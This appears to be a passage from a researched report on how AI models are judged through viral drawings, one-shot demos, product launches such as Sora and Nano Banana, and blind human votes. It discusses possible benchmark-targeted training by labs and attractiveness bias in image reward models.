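A low rank could simply mean that pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle pictures. Castillo therefore fitted a regression that accounts for difficulty:

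score = company + combination + pelican boost + bicycle boost + extra boost for both + error.

The "company" term measures how well a company's model draws in general, and the "combination" term measures how hard each pairing is for all seven models. The three boosts measure whether a company does better on pelicans, on bicycles, or on pelicans riding bicycles than its other drawings would predict. A company that trained only on that pairing should have a large boost for it.

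| Boost | Estimates, in rating points | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans on any vehicle | −0.11 to +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Bicycles with any animal | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.022 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Extra for a pelican on a bicycle | highest: +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 (GLM-5.2) |

A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Only Gemini's bicycle boost met that threshold, but Castillo ran 21 such tests, so he would expect about one to meet it by chance.

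GLM-5.2's boost of 0.35 points for a pelican on a bicycle was not significant (p = 0.12), but those figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to +0.8, which doesn't rule out a real boost. Each model drew only three pelicans on bicycles, so the intervals were wide, about ±0.6 points on average, and the experiment could have missed a modest amount of special training.

Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorized a scene. The pelican on a bicycle was the only combination in which all 21 pictures faced right. But 81% of all bicycle pictures and 78% of all pelican pictures also faced right, as did 20 of 21 antelopes on scooters. Details such as suns and scarves were no more repetitive in the pelican-bicycle pictures than in other combinations. Willison, who had previously only spot-checked other animals and vehicles, called the study an excellent piece of work.

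The regression also cannot detect a boost shared equally by all seven companies, because it compares each company with their average. If all seven had trained on pelicans riding bicycles to the same extent, the combination would look easier than it is. Its rank of 42nd makes a large shared boost unlikely, but nobody knows where it would rank without special training.

### Training on drawings in general

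Willison had already argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) that a company that cheated would get caught, because its model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that OpenAI does not repeatedly adjust its models to raise their scores on it. The denial covers all SVG art, but it comes from an interested party and predates GPT-6 Astra by ten months.

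Willison's check and Castillo's experiment would both fail to detect training on drawings in general, which Castillo calls "SVGmaxxing". Such training would raise the scores for pelicans, otters and whales together, so the results would look the same as those from a better model. This kind of training is feasible. Willison describes a project in which Surya Narreddi used reinforcement learning to get a Qwen model to paint watercolor-style pictures in code.

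Google is the most likely example. Castillo writes that Google openly optimizes SVG generation, and Willison says it is the only company where he knows staff have invested in SVG specifically. But Google may have done this for web developers, who use SVGs, rather than to please people on social media. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page promotes converting static SVGs into animations as a way to speed up web development. There is also no evidence that the work on drawings made Gemini worse at anything else.

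One way to check whether a model was trained on drawing in general is to compare its drawings with its other abilities. In April 2026, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, small enough to run on Willison's laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) admitted to "a little glint of suspicion". He then tried a test he had kept secret, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing.

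The flamingo drawing is evidence against the developer having trained the small model on pelicans alone. But training on drawings in general would explain why it beat a much stronger model on two unusual drawings. Five pictures judged by one person are not enough to show that this happened, and Opus 4.7 may just have been unusually bad at drawing bicycles.

### How well the pelican tracked ability

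In the same post, Willison defended the test's record, arguing that for most of its history, models that drew better pelicans were also more useful in general, and that the drawings had improved from junk in 2024 to usable illustrations. After the Qwen result, he thought this correlation no longer held. In May, he told a conference audience that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark" (*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, 2026).

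The drawings still contain some information. In November 2026, Willison compared three Gemini 4 models and judged Carbon's pelicans best, Neon's second and Hydrogen's worst. Hydrogen also scores lowest of the three on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, with 54. But Neon scores 61 and Carbon 60, the reverse of their order in Willison's ranking. At the high setting, Carbon used about 20,300 tokens on its picture and Neon 9,700, so the sailor cap and fish basket in Carbon's picture may be due as much to the extra tokens as to ability.

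### One-shot games and loose requests

With newer models, people have moved on to larger demos, such as 3D games and animated websites made from one prompt. In September 2026, a mechanical butterfly drew wide attention online. An anonymous model that many people took to be an unreleased Gemini 4 Pro had coded it for a developer on Arena, using Three.js, a library for 3D graphics in a browser. *Gemini 4 Pro首测夯爆了！谷歌偷偷杀回第一* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model took ten minutes and Claude Fable 5.1 about thirty. The article treats that gap as decisive, although it comes from a single comparison. The butterfly came from a blind contest, but its popularity online is evidence of what people share, not how they vote.

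Many of these requests leave almost everything to the model. Willison once asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to "make me a cool thing in html", and it made one in 13 seconds. Any cool thing would have counted as a success. The programmer ThePrimeagen makes the same point about one-shot games in a video summarized in *AI one-shot game demos vs. actually finished games ("demo porn")*. Someone who asks an image model for a crab is happy with any crab, but a game designer usually wants a specific crab.

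A specific request can be much harder to satisfy than a vague one. Suppose a model gets each detail of a game right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will satisfy a user who cares about only one detail in 90% of attempts, but a user who cares about ten in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

According to ThePrimeagen, AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer's one-shot stick-figure golf game looked passable almost immediately. Shumer then spent two more hours on it with Claude Opus 5, using 72 million tokens at a cost of $117, but the game reached only about 25% of what he had envisioned. This is one person's estimate for one game, and two hours is very little time in game development, but it suggests that early progress is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

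ThePrimeagen also rejects the view that these demos are fake. They show a real advance, since the models of 2024 could barely draw a bicycle, let alone program a playable 3D world. But a short clip doesn't show whether a game stays fun for an hour or whether anything behind a website's interface works.

### Posting the successes

Even an honest clip can exaggerate how reliable a model is. Suppose a model produces a good game in 60% of attempts, and a user tries five times and posts the best result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

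1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%,

while the chance that all five succeed is

0.6⁵ = 8%.

A model that succeeds 95% of the time would also almost certainly give this user something to post, so the clip hardly helps viewers tell the two models apart. Five successes out of five would be much more informative, because the better model does that 77% of the time.

The same selection can happen even when each person tries only once. If a model produces a striking result in only 2% of attempts and 200 people each try once, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them gets such a result. That person can truthfully write "first try". The others have less reason to post, unless a failure is funny enough to share. Companies can use the same best-of-N selection on leaderboards, but here nobody has to organize it.

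A single success still shows that a model can do something, which matters if earlier models never could. It doesn't show how often.

### Single tries and consistent success

*Humanity's First Exam* measures that difference on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times.

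If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers avoid the mistake, so the chance that all four are correct is 33%. For a family of four such questions, the chance that all four answers to every question are correct is 0.33⁴, or about 1%, although at least one of the four answers to each question is certain to be correct.

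The table shows results for four of the models. The last column shows the result expected from the single-try accuracy if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 right | All 16 right | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
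| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

These four models are nearly indistinguishable when judged by their best answer, but the strongest is five times as good as the weakest when judged by whether they are always right. An audience that sees only successes gets much the same picture as someone who reads only the middle column.

All four models were still more consistent than they would have been if their attempts were independent, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The calculation for the five attempts at a game therefore doesn't hold if a model always fails at that kind of game. Trying the same prompt again won't help in that case, but switching to a prompt that is known to work will, and famous prompts make it easy to find one.

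These questions have short answers, and Kelly and colleagues chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so the percentages don't apply to games or websites. Human volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, a lower score than the best models got. Nobody tested whether the volunteers could get 16 in a row.

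## Viral image and video launches and company priorities

A widely shared pelican drawing is good publicity for the company whose model made it, but it is hard to tell whether it brings in customers. The evidence is better for three launches in 2025: ChatGPT's image generator, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's Sora app. People posted the pictures or videos they made with these tools, and others signed up to make their own. This is virality in the strict sense, although the published figures mostly measure its effects, such as sign-ups and downloads, rather than the sharing itself.

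### The Studio Ghibli pictures

OpenAI released its ChatGPT image generator on March 25, 2025. Users soon discovered it could redraw a family photo in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio known for Hayao Miyazaki's films. The trend was especially strong in India, where the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar posted a Ghibli-style picture and a government account posted several of the prime minister. In *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*, Orosz (2025) interviewed two of OpenAI's engineering leaders about the weeks after the launch.

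According to Orosz, 100 million new users signed up in the first week, and users made 700 million images. On March 31, a million people joined within an hour. ChatGPT took five days to reach its first million users in 2022, as Morris (2025) noted in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million new and existing users had made the images, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. If all 100 million new users made images, they were about three quarters of the people who tried the feature. That share seems high for a product that was already so popular, so the 100 million figure may be too high.

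OpenAI had planned to give free users access to the image generator on the first day but postponed it because paying customers were already overloading the system. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that Altman wrote that the company's graphics processors were "melting" and limited how many images people could make. The original software had to finish each image once it had started, so it couldn't postpone work until demand fell. Over a few days and nights, engineers built a second version that let free users' requests wait in a queue. While they worked, the databases became overloaded and the sign-up system nearly failed.

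In May, Altman said the surge had also forced OpenAI to borrow computing capacity from research and slow down some features, according to Okemwa in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. This is direct testimony that public sharing changed how OpenAI used its chips. But the change was temporary, and almost any company would have done the same to keep an overloaded service running.

OpenAI does not seem to have planned for a craze. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, told Orosz that the launch was "orders of magnitude larger than anything we've seen so far". The team had expected growth similar to what followed the launch of DALL-E 3, the image feature released in October 2023. The result must still have impressed the company. Fortune (2025) reported that by mid-April Altman was saying the user base had doubled within a few weeks. Orosz lists new users who kept using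 ChatGPT among the problems the engineers had not expected.

### Nano Banana and Gemini's growth

Google released Nano Banana, an image editor in its Gemini app, on August 26, 2025. The name came from the alias Google had used when testing the model on Arena. People could upload a photo, describe a change and keep adjusting the result. A popular request was to turn a person or pet into a toy figurine. Google encouraged this trend with a September 1 post explaining how to make one.

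By September 4, the editor had brought 10 million new users to the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google (2025). Another 13 million joined in the next four days, Google vice president Josh Woodward wrote in a post quoted by ForkLog. That was about three times the rate of the first nine days, as one would expect if each picture prompted other people to try the app. 9to5Google's *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app* reported that Gemini then became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, ahead of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, congratulated the team and called it "just the start", according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini is now #1 in the App Store*.

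Google says Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* links this growth to the image generator. The 23 million new users from the tool's first two weeks equal about a ninth of the increase. It may have attracted many more in September and October, but Google was also promoting Gemini through its other products, and nobody has published a breakdown.

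*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), a review from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes Nano Banana as "a big driver" of Gemini's faster growth. Monthly user totals also include people who open an app once to make a figurine image. The review cites estimates that 21% of Gemini's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with 36% of ChatGPT's.

Google kept investing in the editor and released a Pro version in November. Demand again exceeded capacity, and Google cut free users to two Pro images a day, as TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro* reported. Google CEO Sundar Pichai announced the 650 million figure on November 18, and Altman declared his "code red" at OpenAI two weeks later. By then, Google's new Gemini 3 model had also beaten OpenAI's on benchmarks, so viral pictures were at most one reason for the "code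 red".

### Sora's first months

OpenAI first showed its video model, Sora, in February 2024. Altman asked people on X to suggest scenes and posted the results, ten months before the public could use the model. On September 30, 2025, the company released an app of the same name, which had a TikTok-style feed of AI-generated videos and let people put themselves in them.

The Sora app was designed to spread beyond its own feed. Users could easily post their videos on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok, and each repost was free publicity, as Broderick and Bumas point out in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*. Although Sora ran only on iPhones and required an invitation, it topped Apple's App Store after four days and passed a million downloads after five, sooner than ChatGPT's app had.

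Broderick and Bumas also give the monthly downloads:

| Month in 2025 | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| October | 2.7 million | not yet available |
| November | 1.9 million | 1.4 million |
| December | 1.5 million | 1.7 million |

Sora's Android version masked a 44% drop in iPhone downloads over two months. TikTok had more than 18 million downloads in December alone. Sharing of Sora videos seems to have faded even faster than downloads. The most successful reposts on two popular accounts came from the first week or two, and only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora reached a million views in the first half of December.

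Most people who tried the app didn't stay. Moore and Moore cite an estimate that fewer than 8% of users were still active 30 days after installing it, compared with more than 30% for the top consumer apps. At that rate, the first 12 million downloads would leave fewer than a million active users. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026) reported consistent figures from another firm, with worldwide users peaking at about a million soon after launch and later falling below 500,000. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 4.7 million for March 2026, but it counts everyone who used the app during the month.

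### What the videos cost

A social network can usually afford users who only watch, because showing an existing video to one more person costs little. OpenAI tried to discourage passive watching. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, members of the Sora team said that nearly everyone made a video on the first day and that 70% of returning users made one. This may be healthier than endless scrolling, but it made loyal users expensive because they kept generating new videos.

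Sora was losing about $1 million a day, a person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel. Forbes had earlier estimated the cost at nearly $15 million a day, a figure that Windows Central repeated. The calculation was

4.5 million users × 25% × 10 videos a day × $1.30 per video ≈ $14.6 million.

The Forbes estimate assumes that 1.1 million people each made ten videos every day, which is more users than the app had at its peak by Jin and Toonkel's figures. The lower estimate is more believable, although it is a loss after revenue, while the Forbes figure is a cost before revenue. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable". On November 28 he limited free users to six videos a day, again because the processors were "melting".

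### From pause to shutdown

Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman told staff in the code-red memo of December 2025 to pause side projects, including Sora, for eight weeks. Despite this order, OpenAI announced that same month that Disney would license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

The pause didn't lead to a recovery. By March, OpenAI needed chips for a new model, codenamed Spud, for coding and business products. The Sora team was about to train another video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI calculated the cost and canceled it. According to Calcalist's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company couldn't let itself be distracted from products that help people work.

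On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, less than six months after launching the app. Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement. Disney's planned investment never went ahead, and no money changed hands, a source told Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). OpenAI closed the app on April 26 and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

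OpenAI's stated reason was that it was giving computing power to the work with the most long-term economic value. The Sora researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics. The need for computing power is a more convincing explanation than the loss of a million dollars a day alone, which comes to $365 million a year, less than 2% of the $20 billion in revenue OpenAI reported for 2025. OpenAI could have covered that loss for a popular product, but chips generating videos couldn't run Spud at the same time.

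### Edited videos, teasers and launch dates

Companies also try to start the sharing themselves. When Google introduced its first Gemini models in December 2023, it published a video in which a man draws a duck and plays hand games while Gemini appears to watch and answer aloud. Google then acknowledged that it had given the model still frames and written prompts. Gemini seems to recognize rock-paper-scissors from the gestures alone in the video, but the prompt in Google's write-up included the hint that it was a game.

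In a note under the video, Google said it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but it didn't mention the still frames. This goes further than picking the best of several outputs. The model produced the answers, but viewers thought they were seeing a live spoken conversation about moving images, which had not taken place.

The 2025 launches relied less on staged videos because users supplied the clips. Companies built anticipation in other ways. Google employees posted banana emojis while people were still guessing who had made the anonymous image model on Arena. On the eve of GPT-5's launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. Invitation codes for OpenAI's Sora were scarce, and people scrambled to get one.

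OpenAI also invited a group of developers, including Simon Willison, to its office to try GPT-5 before its release. Willison disclosed that he had signed a confidentiality agreement and a waiver allowing OpenAI to film him. Such previews give reviewers time to test a model properly, but the company chooses the guests and can use the most enthusiastic reactions in its videos. Companies also pay for some promotion. CNBC reported in early 2026 that Google and Microsoft had offered some creators hundreds of thousands of dollars to promote their AI products. It is unclear how much this promotion affects what companies build.

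Competition for attention has affected release dates, which may have harmed qualities that users can't easily see, such as safety. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to draw attention away from Google, that safety staff had only nine days for their tests, and that OpenAI approved the model before all the evaluation data were ready. The tight deadline left less time to find safety problems, though it doesn't prove that the model was unsafe.

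GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, ten days after the code red. According to Schechner and colleagues, executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve it. OpenAI advertised the model for spreadsheets, presentations and code, so it was hardly made for sharing on social media. Google's lead on benchmarks and the competition for business customers explain the hurry better than a wish to go viral does.

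### Attention or ordinary product bets

All three launches could have been ordinary bets on useful features. People have many uses for a tool that edits photos or draws a diagram with readable labels, and OpenAI's engineers didn't foresee the Ghibli craze. The image generators therefore provide little evidence that either company designed a product to go viral.

Sora is a stronger case, but its target wasn't hidden. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) described the app as an attempt to capture attention, and possibly advertising money, from TikTok and its rivals. Before the launch, some employees objected that a social app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand. Altman replied to public criticism on X that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that it was also nice to make people smile and perhaps earn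 some money. By that account, OpenAI sought attention to help pay for research.

Jin and Toonkel report that some OpenAI researchers were surprised by how much computing power the Sora team received, since video tools earned little and didn't improve the language models. This supports the idea that attention can attract resources, but many new products earn little at first, and OpenAI also expected video research to help with robotics. None of the reporting shows that OpenAI built the Sora app to repeat the success of the Ghibli craze, and Altman had already sought advice on a separate social media project in early 2025.

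There is also little evidence of harm to other work. In August 2026, Altman admitted that OpenAI had made "missteps" in product direction and had fallen behind in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), which reported the remark, lists Sora among the side projects that the company then wound down. The chips used for Sora might have helped other projects, but nobody has shown that the app made any particular model worse.

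Sora's closure shows that a spectacular launch can't protect a project for long. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have dropped an expensive app that stayed popular, because much of Sora's audience had left before OpenAI took away its chips. Sora had also lost its technical lead. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on a leaderboard of video models when OpenAI announced the closure, and suggests that impressive demos may no longer be enough to establish leadership.

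Some people were still interested in AI video. Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March 2026, well ahead of Sora, and its weekly use rose 4% after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI kept investing in image generation, which costs much less than video. Later in 2026, it reported that use of ChatGPT Images 2.0 had grown by more than 50% in recent weeks, according to LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%*.

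## Votes on images, 3D objects and websites

Blind votes on images, 3D objects and websites are better evidence of why someone prefers one picture to another than sign-ups and downloads, which show only that people wanted to make Ghibli pictures and toy figurines.

### Color and lighting in 3D Arena

Visitors to 3D Arena, a site hosted by the AI platform Hugging Face, compare 3D objects that two anonymous models built from the same picture. They can rotate and zoom in on both objects before voting. Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, analyzed 123,243 votes on 19 models.

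Most of the models produce a mesh, a surface made of connected polygons. Many also wrap a color image, called a texture, around it. Models with textures scored 144 points higher on average than those without, which corresponds to winning about 70% of direct contests. But the two groups contain different models, so texture may not explain the whole gap. One model without textures, Hi3DGen, scored higher than several with them.

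The TRELLIS system allows a cleaner comparison because it competed in two forms, one producing a mesh and the other a Gaussian splat, which represents an object as a cloud of soft colored blobs. Both use the same underlying model, yet the splat version scored 78 points higher, enough to win about 61% of direct contests. Ebert attributes this to rendering. The viewer lights and shades meshes but shows splats without simulated lighting, so splats look bright and vivid. Meshes are more useful for most professional work because splats are hard to animate or edit and fit poorly into existing 3D software.

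Across all models, splats led meshes by an average of only 16.6 points. This average is weighted toward LGM, which ranked 16th and accounted for about 60% of the votes on splats. The other two splat systems ranked first and second.

Professional artists also need clean topology, an orderly arrangement of polygons that lets a surface bend properly in animation. One entry on 3D Arena used a tool designed for clean topology to rebuild the surfaces of objects from a model called InstantMesh. InstantMesh scored 1278 by itself, while the rebuilt version scored 1016 and came 18th of 19. This doesn't prove that voters dislike clean topology, because the rebuilt objects had very few polygons, mostly under 1,000, and had probably lost visible detail too.

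Voters could have checked the topology, as the site displays each object's polygon count and has a wireframe view. Ebert doesn't report how many used it. He describes a gap between what people say they value and how they vote, but his evidence for what they say comes from industry practice and informal comments. Perhaps most voters were not animators; someone who needs an object for a presentation loses nothing by choosing the brighter one. Ebert suggests a separate vote in which people see only the wireframe and the polygon count, which would give topology its own score.

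He also writes that research groups have acknowledged that the rankings influence their priorities. If so, developers are acting on these votes, but he doesn't name any of the groups or describe a decision the rankings influenced.

### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people mistake a beautiful subject for a good image. They told 47 participants that they would see AI-generated faces and asked each to rank the faces in 20 sets of four, but two faces in every set were real photographs. They asked some participants to rank by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Participants also rated how attractive they found each face, from 0 to 100.

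The main test used only the real photographs, so defects in generated images couldn't affect it. Participants tended to rank the person they found more attractive higher, even when their instructions mentioned only quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger among those who ranked by aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have adjusted some ratings to fit their earlier choices.

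To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues treated the photographs and the generated faces as two competing models. From each set they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, and used the participants' rankings to decide the winner. Both sides started with an Elo rating of 1500. They ran the contests 10,000 times in random order and averaged the final ratings. They then repeated the simulation with the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face from each set.

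| Pairing | Attractiveness: photograph | Attractiveness: generated | Final rating: photograph | Final rating: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive photograph, more attractive generated face | 34.1 | 67.9 | 1438 | 1562 |
| More attractive photograph, less attractive generated face | 63.5 | 53.7 | 1506 | 1494 |

In the first pairing, the generated faces led by 124 points, enough to win about 67% of contests. In the second, the photographs led by 12. These leads aren't directly comparable, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first pairing and 10 in the second. A straight line through both results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. This rough estimate from two data points suggests that participants saw no advantage in a real photograph. Attractiveness may therefore have decided contests between images that otherwise looked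 equally good, which is less worrying than if it had outweighed obvious flaws.

Mannering and colleagues say the simulation demonstrates a weakness and does not measure any existing leaderboard. People also ask image models for many things besides faces, so the effect on a general ranking would be smaller.

### From raters' taste to generated faces

The same researchers looked for this bias in five reward models that developers use to train and evaluate image generators. They took 100 faces, edited 40 attributes one at a time and measured how closely each edit correlated with the reward. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation in four of the models, between 0.49 and 0.68. In ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. This may be because the people whose choices trained ImageReward were told to judge fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt, with no mention of personal taste.

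An edit meant to change attractiveness can also change other things, such as image quality. But HPSv3, one of the four, also gave higher scores to unedited photographs of more attractive people, with a correlation of 0.35.

A biased reward can override what the user asked for. Mannering and colleagues gave the image generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They then adjusted the random noise from which it starts each picture, in 20 steps, to raise the score from another of the reward models, HPSv2.1. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but the faces' predicted attractiveness also rose, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the pictures no longer matched the prompt. When the researchers used HPSv2.1 to fine-tune an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, its faces also became more attractive, younger and more often female.

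Training image generators on human preferences is common. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of the 18 models on Arena's open-weight image leaderboard. Ten were trained this way, three were not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. This doesn't show that any of the ten was trained on Arena's own votes.

The researchers also tested a correction:

corrected score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁.

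They chose β₀ and β₁ so that the corrected score contained as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This closely resembles style control, but it adjusts the reward. They did not train a generator on the corrected scores, so the correction's effect on generated images is unknown.

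### Websites that voters can try

Voters can learn more about a website than about a picture because they can use the site. *BigCodeArena*, a platform for comparing generated code, lets people run the programs before they vote, and its 2025 paper cites earlier studies in which people often misjudged code they hadn't run. Arena's website contests, first called WebDev Arena and later Code Arena, also show voters working pages.

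These voters do punish failures they can see. Arena reported that "both bad" votes made up a much larger share of ties in WebDev Arena than in Chatbot Arena. It linked these votes to code that wouldn't compile or relied on nonexistent libraries.

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, compared such votes with an automated test. The researchers had an AI agent explore each web app like a software tester and steered it toward code that had not yet run. AI judges then scored the app's looks, its usability and how well it met the user's requirements. The test's result matched the human vote in 168 of 197 cases (85.3%), all taken from an internal copy of Code Arena.

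However, six annotators had first reviewed every vote and changed those they considered irresponsible. The 85.3% therefore measures agreement with more careful judgments than a public leaderboard normally collects.

Most disagreements involved apps with similar scores. Among the 50 pairs with the widest score gaps, the vote differed from the test result only once, over a Sudoku game. The voter chose a polished app that crashed when the player tried to start the game, rather than a sparse-looking one that worked. The annotators let the vote stand. Liu and colleagues caution that the vote doesn't show how the voter weighed looks against function, and the voter may never have reached the crash. One would expect this kind of mistake from an audience that judges by appearance, but one case in 50 suggests that it is rare when one app is clearly better overall.

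### Do good looks mean good function?

Across the 17 models in the Tencent test, average scores for looks and usability had a correlation of 0.85, so a model that makes better-looking apps usually makes more usable ones too. Across individual apps, the correlation was only 0.36.

The first figure is reassuring about leaderboards, which average over many apps. The second matters more for training, because a reward model scores one app at a time. If it relies on looks, it will often reward the less usable app. But part of the difference between the two figures may be noise, because AI judges' errors on individual apps lower the correlation but mostly cancel out in an average over 369 apps.

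Some whole models were also exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest for looks by a wide margin but ranked sixth for usability. MiniMax-M3 was close to average for looks and last for usability.

An earlier Tencent benchmark, *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also found that models with high visual scores had high code scores. It tested more than 30 models on 1,825 tasks, such as making games, charts and web apps. An AI judge received the code and three screenshots, taken before, during and after an interaction, and scored five visual criteria and five code criteria. Because the same judge gave both sets of scores, an attractive screenshot may have raised the code scores.

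The benchmark's ranking was 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, on a measure of how far models' positions differ between two lists. The benchmark ranked OpenAI's o3-mini higher than the voters did. According to *ArtifactsBench*, o3-mini's strengths were in robustness and other qualities of code that human votes "may underweight". This is a plausible example of voters not rewarding a hidden quality, although it is only one model.

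The researchers also compared the judge's choices with those of experienced front-end engineers. When given both code and screenshots, the judge agreed with the engineers on 90.95% of pairs. Agreement fell to about 79% without the screenshots and 75% without the code. Appearance alone was therefore a useful guide to which app experts would prefer, but it left out much that mattered to them.

Appearance is also part of what people ask for. In the newer Tencent test, 935 of the 5,088 requirements concern visual matters such as layout and style, so choosing the more attractive of two working pages is sensible.

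### Using a site instead of looking at it

In October 2026, researchers from Arena and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 6,858 Code Arena votes and released 6,390 of them. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, tried to predict which website each voter had chosen. They gave an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Votes predicted correctly |
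|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording of an AI agent using the site | 69.1% |

The recordings helped, which suggests that voters respond to how a site behaves as well as how it looks. But the gain over a screenshot was small, and another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly. Averaged over several judges, the recordings helped most with simulations and games, where a screenshot leaves out the most.

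A separate experiment on 3,327 pairs of games removed the code. A reward model given only the first frame of each game predicted 64.4% of votes. Given up to 26 frames from a recording, it predicted 69.3%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the first frame alone provided about three quarters of the improvement over chance. Sharper screenshots barely improved its predictions. A well-drawn opening screen may also be a sign of a well-made game, so these results don't show that three quarters of each vote depended on looks.

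Voters in the main dataset spent a median of 188 seconds with the two sites before voting. But Chi and colleagues had excluded anyone who took less than a minute, as well as ties and sites that failed to build, so their data can't show how hasty voters behave or how voters react to a site that doesn't load.

Using an app also reveals faults that are easy to miss in its code. For a second dataset, the researchers collected 412 requirements for games, such as the player being able to stand on a platform, and recorded whether each one was met. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 63.0% of the unmet requirements by reading the code and 71.1% when it could also play the game.

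Chi and colleagues then built two reward models from earlier Code Arena votes, one using only code and the other only recordings of sites in use. They used each to train a copy of the same 9-billion-parameter model. The copy trained with the recording-based reward model failed to produce a working build 11.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the other, and wrote 35.7% less code. An AI judge also preferred its sites to the original model's more often than not.

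Both reward models in this experiment had learned from the same kind of votes, but what each could observe affected how reliable the results were. Both training runs also penalized failed builds, so neither optimized for approval alone. These penalties would not catch a site that builds successfully but has a form that doesn't save anything.

### Training code to look good

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, made appearance an explicit training target. Their team at Microsoft Research Asia started with two small models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The models first imitated examples of attractive charts and web pages. Reinforcement learning on web pages followed, with the reward

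0.8 × appearance + 0.1 × interaction + 0.1 × valid code.

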